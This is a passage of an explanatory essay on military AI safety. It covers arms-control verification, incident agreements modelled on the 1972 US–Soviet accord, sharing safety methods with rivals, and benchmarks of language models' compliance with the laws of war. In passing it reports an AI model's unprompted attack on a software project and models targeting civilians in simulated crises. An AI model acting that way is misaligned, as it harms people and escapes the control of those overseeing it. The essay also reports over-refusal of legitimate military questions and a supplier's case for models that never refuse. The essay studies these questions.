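Even that chance may be hard to achieve with software. A satellite can count missile silos, but a drone whose network has passed thousands of trials looks exactly like one whose network has passed none. Horowitz and Scharre call this a major hurdle for arms control. A state could let foreign inspectors examine the network, but their government could use a copy to design camouflage that fools the drone. The state could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology gives little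 evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when no agreed rules define an offence.

A state that holds back because it trusts an agreement is exposed if its rival cheats. Horowitz and Scharre think this may be a particular concern for democracies, which are often more likely to keep the agreements they sign.

A machine's public behaviour is easier to check than its code. If a navy watches a rival's drone boats keep an agreed distance in 59 independent encounters, it can be 95 percent confident that the boats break the rule in fewer than 5 percent of similar encounters. But the navy cannot tell what the boats would do in a wartime mode that the rival has never switched on, so rules about conduct are most useful in peacetime and in crises, when neither side wants an accident to start a war.

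### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as giving notice or exchanging information, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Horowitz and Scharre suggest several that don't require anyone to inspect code. One is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", under which states would follow common rules for how their drones behave near each other, give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and keep a communication channel open for questions. If a drone boat then rammed a foreign ship, the owner could quickly explain that it had malfunctioned. The other side might not believe the explanation, but without the channel it would have to guess why the boat hit its ship.

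States could also mark autonomous machines with paint, lights or radio signals. These signals are easy to add and to fake, so they help only where both sides gain from honest signals. Clear signals are also hard to design, because one boat may have several modes. After the towboat accident in California, engineers had to make it easier to see which mode the US Navy's own boats were in. A foreign captain would know far less about what each signal meant, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that a trusted but misunderstood signal could be worse than no signal.

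Another proposal is for states to exchange test standards. A government would publish how it tests military AI but keep the results for particular weapons secret, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews. Outsiders could not verify that the government follows its published procedure, but they could ask specific questions about it, and the government's own testers could cite the procedure when told to hurry.

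Rules of this sort survive only while following them puts a state at little disadvantage. The old law of naval warfare let warships capture merchant vessels if they provided for the crews' safety. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that drones must broadcast their position would probably fail in the same way once fighting began.

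Other agreements between rivals have had mixed results. China and India's agreements on their disputed border did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably reduced deaths. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents between their forces continued.

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also scheduled talks on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published sentence about the channel. The American one refers to "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the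 Chinese one to "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a collision between two drone boats would go through this channel or the military one. Trump had turned down calls for wider cooperation by 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The incident channel can work without wider cooperation, as long as officials on both sides know what to report and have permission to answer.

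Little detailed work exists on how an agreement on autonomous incidents would work in practice. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether one is feasible. In the charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a workshop participant guesses that the one-day event involved more hours of thought on such measures for autonomous systems than all previous work combined.

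### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

The model for these proposals is an agreement between the American and Soviet navies. In the late 1960s their ships bumped each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. They reached agreement after only two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to naval staffs handling the practical details away from political attention.

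Under the agreement, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance when watching the other side, and use accepted international signals. They could not simulate attacks on each other or shine lights at each other's bridges. Each navy normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, shared information about incidents through naval attachés, and met the other once a year to review the record. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons.

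The Incidents at Sea Agreement faced its hardest early test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the USS Harlan County went to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. American officials considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans attended and raised the incidents, but declined the lavish social programme.

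The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was not a neutral source, because his navy was one of the two parties, and better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline. But the changes that followed specific complaints are good evidence that the reviews had an effect, and those changes came when relations were poor.

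The agreement suited navies because each captain could see a breach, and because a collision endangered both crews. Rules for drone boats could use the same notices, signals and annual reviews. Engineers might correct bad behaviour faster than admirals can, by updating every boat at once, but an update could also introduce a new fault across the fleet.

Other features do not carry over so well. The owner of an uncrewed boat risks none of its own sailors in a collision, so it may tolerate bolder manoeuvres. Under the 1972 agreement, aircraft commanders are also to use "the greatest caution and prudence", a phrase an officer can interpret but a program cannot follow without numbers. Even a precise number can cause trouble in situations it doesn't suit, as the US Navy's 80-metre rule did for a boat on a tow line.

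### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Beyond rules for encounters, Danzig wants the United States to help its opponents control their own systems, because a rival's accident can affect everyone. It would do this through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans.

A state can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to share safety advice with a rival. If a failure of the rival's system would do the state 8 units of harm, advice that cuts the probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.05 prevents 2 units of harm on average. Sharing is worthwhile if the rival's improved weapon does less than 2 units of extra damage. Advice on nuclear warning software would prevent far more harm, because a false alarm could lead the rival to destroy the state's cities. The state has less reason to share advice on a drone that hunts tanks, because most failures would waste the rival's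 ammunition or kill the rival's own troops and nearby civilians, while better aim would destroy more of the state's tanks.

The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks as a case of a country making its rival safer to protect itself. Earlier contacts between experts were critical to that cooperation. Official contacts between the US and China on nuclear security have since broken down, according to the NTI, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met for unofficial talks in China in July 2026.

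A lock on a bomb is unusually easy to share because it controls who can use the bomb without making it more powerful. It may still help its owner militarily, since a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons among more bases. AI safety methods are much harder to separate from performance. Training that stops a drone from mistaking farm trucks for army trucks also leaves it more ammunition for real targets, and training it to resist printed patches designed to fool it makes it harder for the other side to hide. Horowitz and Scharre accept that any successful exchange on testing could improve an adversary's weapons. Governments would have to decide whether a reliable enemy weapon is more dangerous to them than an erratic one.

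RAND suggests that the United States avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on topics such as risk management and incident reporting. But even an incident report can reveal too much. If a state tells its rival that a drone misread vehicles in snow, the rival learns to move its tanks when it snows. Reports between rivals will therefore probably cover what happened and whether anyone intended it, but not the cause.

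Joint civilian research is another option, which Horowitz and Scharre compare to the US–Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975. Many safety methods are already public. Engineers in any country can read how conformal prediction works, for example, so a joint project on it would give a rival little new information. The labelled pictures and test results that make such a method work on a particular weapon are far more valuable to an enemy, and governments have little reason to share them.

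## Does making military AI reliable make it safer?

Sharing safety methods with a rival can backfire, because a method that makes the rival's weapons safer may also make them more effective. Helping one's own armed forces raises the same concern. Researchers who do this can reply that the forces will adopt AI tools anyway, and that nearly everyone is better off if those tools behave as designed. A pacifist and a general disagree about whether a targeting program should exist, but neither wants it to mistake a school for a barracks. By this argument, safety research is valuable regardless of how much AI armed forces should adopt.

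Even severe critics accept part of this. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that neglecting basic safety engineering endangers soldiers as well as civilians. But the argument needs four assumptions:

- The force would adopt roughly the same tools without the researchers' help.
- A tool usually does less harm when it does what its commanders intended than when it does something else.
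- Better reliability does not increase use so much, or move the tool into such risky roles, that total harm rises.
- The research makes systems more dependable, or exposes the ones that are not, and does not merely make them look acceptable.

There is good evidence that armed forces do not wait for any one group's help. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for its classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The other assumptions are more doubtful.

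### Reliability, lawfulness and wise use

On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia beyond their operators' control. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones had learned from their training data to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all.

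The miscalculation was a failure of reliability, and a drone that flew correctly might have spared those three people. But it would have attacked the canisters, and Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. A canister at a petrol station is normally civilian property. It becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage, and a picture of the canister rarely shows either. Training the drone to recognise canisters more accurately would make such attacks more efficient, but it wouldn't make them any more lawful.

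A lawful attack can also be unwise. Suppose a force uses perfectly reliable drones to answer every border incident within seconds. The drones might hit only soldiers who had fired first and still start a war that neither government wanted. Paul Scharre, whom Rodriguez quotes, asks how anyone would control escalation, or end a war, at superhuman speeds, and more accurate targeting does not solve that problem.

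Rodriguez also describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to report an attack to his superiors, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false. A program that reliably followed the protocol would have passed the warning on. More reliable sensors would have removed the danger, so the case supports better engineering as well as doubts about strict obedience.

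Making military AI behave as intended therefore most clearly improves safety when it prevents accidents, such as the Patriot shoot-downs, but it does not protect anyone when the order itself is wrong.

### Do obedient models obey unlawful orders?

Language models usually refuse plainly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 explicit requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests.

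Models do worse when nobody points out the violation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran three models through 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945, and the models had to notice for themselves which legal limits applied. Where a limit was relevant, the models' plans respected it between 31 and 92 percent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. Models that noticed more limits also broke fewer, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to overlooking the law rather than defying it. If they are right, failing to teach a model when the law applies is a greater danger than training it to obey. Three of the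 nine models also did the marking, using checklists from military lawyers, so their own high scores deserve some caution.

The smallest models did worst, and these are the ones most likely to fit on a drone or a soldier's laptop. Engineers often compress such models by storing each of their numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. In this experiment, compression damaged legal compliance more than tactics:

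| Model | Legal compliance, before and after | Quality of tactics (0 to 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% → 12.0% | 0.22 → 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% → 14.5% | 0.19 → 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% → 7.5% | 0.17 → 0.10 |

After compression, Qwen3.5-4B kept about four fifths of its score for tactics but less than two fifths of its compliance. The models tested were weak to begin with, and newer ones may do better. Still, a manufacturer that tests only tactics after compressing a model could miss most of the damage.

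Frequent refusals are weak evidence of legal judgement. Refusal and compliance do rise together across the nine models Li and colleagues tested (the correlation is about 0.7), so they overstate their case in calling the two "completely decoupled". But the three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 21 models on 519 prompts drawn from US military law and ethics rules, found that civilian safety tests do not capture those rules, so ordinary safety scores are weak evidence too.

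Armed forces also have reason to want fewer refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who work for a supplier of military AI, found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) that public models refuse many legitimate military questions. They argue for models that never refuse. The Intercept obtained two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI both say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such clause.

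A model that never refuses leaves every legal check to its user. That may be tolerable for a reference tool, because an officer who asks how insurgents plant bombs is probably trying to stop them and still has to decide what to do with the answer. It is harder to accept in an agent that can send orders, because soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders and the agent may be doing work that a soldier used to do. A ministry could test whether a model refuses too much or too little by using pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether refugees are crossing a bridge that is about to be bombed. The model should refuse one request in each pair, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would each get half of them right.

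### More use and riskier roles

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes can cause more harm in total if a force uses it more. Suppose a force carries out $N$ strikes, of which a share $e$ hit the wrong target. If a wrong strike kills $a$ civilians on average and a correct one kills $b$, the expected number of civilian deaths is

$$N\,[\,e\,a + (1-e)\,b\,]$$

With $a$ = 2 and $b$ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers deaths from 195 to 119 per 1,000 strikes. Mistakes fall by 80 percent but deaths fall by only 39 percent, because most of the remaining deaths come from strikes that went as planned. If commanders respond by ordering about 1,640 strikes instead of 1,000, deaths return to about 195. The overall effect also depends on what the extra strikes replace. If they replace shelling that would have killed one civilian for every two targets, more drone strikes would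 save lives.

AI tools do move into riskier work. Project Maven began by analysing drone video. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the project wanted something close to an "everything app", a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. The idea was controversial within the team. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that such technology can shorten the time needed to identify and strike targets, which makes more strikes possible. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that it may work faster than people can check the targets, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

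None of this shows that reliability caused the growth. Software can enter targeting because a colonel planned for it, before anyone has shown that it is ready. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* notes that civilian deaths soared while Israel used AI to track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, but, as with Project Maven, the timing does not prove that the software caused the rise. The X-62A is better evidence that a safety method can open up a new role, since its safety trips helped make it acceptable for experimental software to fly mock dogfights. It also counts against the assumption that forces would adopt the same tools without safety research.

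Safety research can reduce use as well. If tests show that a drone is unfit for snow, a commander has a reason not to use it in winter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that governments uncertain about AI weapons may overestimate them to avoid investing too little, and better measurements could correct that. This objection therefore applies less to research that measures faults than to research that removes them. A force could measure the effect by giving some units an improved version of a tool, leaving similar units with the old one, and comparing the number of strikes as well as errors.

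### The AI Now critique

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI developers and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping safety engineering terms while changing their meaning and lowering the standard.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed ways to analyse the risks of nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk from accepting it. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, and democratic institutions decide how much of that risk society will bear. Starr thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts also made that decision. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000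 people. He developed these ideas during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept that competition with China justifies abandoning them.

Once society has set a limit, engineers can turn it into a target for a particular system. One widely used scale has four levels, ranging from 1 to 10 failures of a safety function in 100 uses at the lowest level to 1 to 10 in 100,000 at the highest. A safety case is then an argument that the system meets its target. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind, in its safety framework, treats the safety case as a source of targets. If a developer sets the target and also argues that its product meets it, nobody independent has decided whether the target is strict enough.

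They make similar complaints about other terms:

- "Safety" has come to mean alignment, or whether a system pursues the intended goals. In engineering it means preventing harm, including harm that follows from the intended goal. (By that definition, a drone that accurately hits fuel canisters at petrol stations is unsafe.)
- "Red-teaming" in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. AI developers use it for probing a model for harmful answers.
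- Developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a probability.
- General benchmarks replace tests for a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

The Pentagon's contracts lend some support to the charge that developers are judging their own risks. Under agreements from July 2025, four AI companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about their own future products. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) describes another problem with safety language. Anthropic had helped make the case that advanced AI was powerful enough to need non-proliferation controls, and the US government then used the same reasoning to argue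 against leaving the technology in private hands.

Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and the courts to agree on how many deaths and what hazards are acceptable, for whom and in which settings. Armed forces would then apply their established testing methods to each use. Elsewhere, the AI Now Institute sees a strong case for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that they are safe enough.

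### How safety researchers can reply

Much of this critique applies to developers rather than to safety research in general. Run-time monitors, and error rates measured in a stated setting, are close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. Many researchers share their distrust of limits that developers set for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on one criterion because it set no numerical thresholds for its deployment safeguards. In Fortune (2026), Freedman and the alignment professor Gillian Hadfield call for independent verification by people outside the companies.

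Some behaviour that Khlaaf and Myers West treated as speculative in 2025 has also happened since, most clearly in Mythos 5's unprompted attack on a software project in July 2026. Khlaaf's answer to such incidents is better containment. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying of a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" before it reached the company's data. She may well be right about test networks, but a military agent needs access to real networks to be useful, so its owner also has to know how it behaves there.

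Starr's limits are hard to transfer to war because armies, unlike nuclear plants, are meant to kill some people, and the law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in each attack. A fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths could start to look like a quota. A limit on a narrower fault, such as the share of civilian vehicles that a drone wrongly flags, avoids this problem. Established military practice is also less democratic than the critique implies, since Directive 3000.09 lets Pentagon officials set the thresholds for autonomous weapons.

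Khlaaf argues separately that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias makes people less likely to catch the software's mistakes. That goes slightly too far, because even imperfect reviewers catch some errors, so a force can tolerate more of them from its software. But imperfect review would not make up for a model that is right only half the time, which she says is often the case.

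These replies do not meet the demand for independent limits. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge newer work that makes general safety arguments easier to check, but object that it still contains no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what is acceptable. Better research methods cannot fix that, because someone other than the researchers has to set the thresholds.

### Whether to work with a defence force

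One reason to take part is that civilian and defence research can strengthen each other. Sofia and colleagues point out that methods from cars, factories and power grids already meet demanding standards, and that defence has to add tests under jamming and deliberate attack. Those tests could also help civilians, because an energy network under sustained cyberattack has much in common with a military command system. Sofia and colleagues claim that the same capabilities apply to both "without modification", which is optimistic because nobody has yet proved many of them under attack.

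Khlaaf and Myers West warn that if armed forces get used to inaccurate AI, police forces, border agencies and energy companies may accept it too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments that see military value in civilian AI may restrict what researchers publish and where they travel. A university laboratory that takes defence money could have to work under classification rules.

They nevertheless urge AI researchers to get involved. Defence officials led the early work on rules with little scientific advice, and armed forces around the world say they lack the expertise to keep their doctrine up to date. Researchers can take part without approving of military AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is an issue of an army journal, yet its academic editors ask whether the arms race in military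 AI is inevitable, and what it would justify if it were.

The strongest practical reason to refuse is that a researcher may lose track of how the work is used. The Intercept found that the scope of the 2025 contracts grew, and the government redacted descriptions of the additions. An amendment from February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work within combatant commands. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. A well-known safety researcher's involvement can also make a programme look more careful than it is.

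Refusing to work on military AI has little direct effect if an equally good replacement is available, and it can do harm if the replacement is less careful. It has more effect when few people have the skill or when many refuse together. Researchers can also choose which kind of work to do. Measuring error rates for an independent test office is easier to justify than improving a weapon's aim for its manufacturer, because the test office can use the results to keep the weapon out of service. In either job, a researcher could ask for a written description of the intended use, the right to leave if that use changes, and a way to report failures to someone outside the programme.

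Those terms would not be enough for the drones in Zaporizhzhia. An engineer who corrected their navigation might have saved three people, but would also have helped the next drone reach the petrol station. Engineers should refuse such work when the intended target is unlawful.
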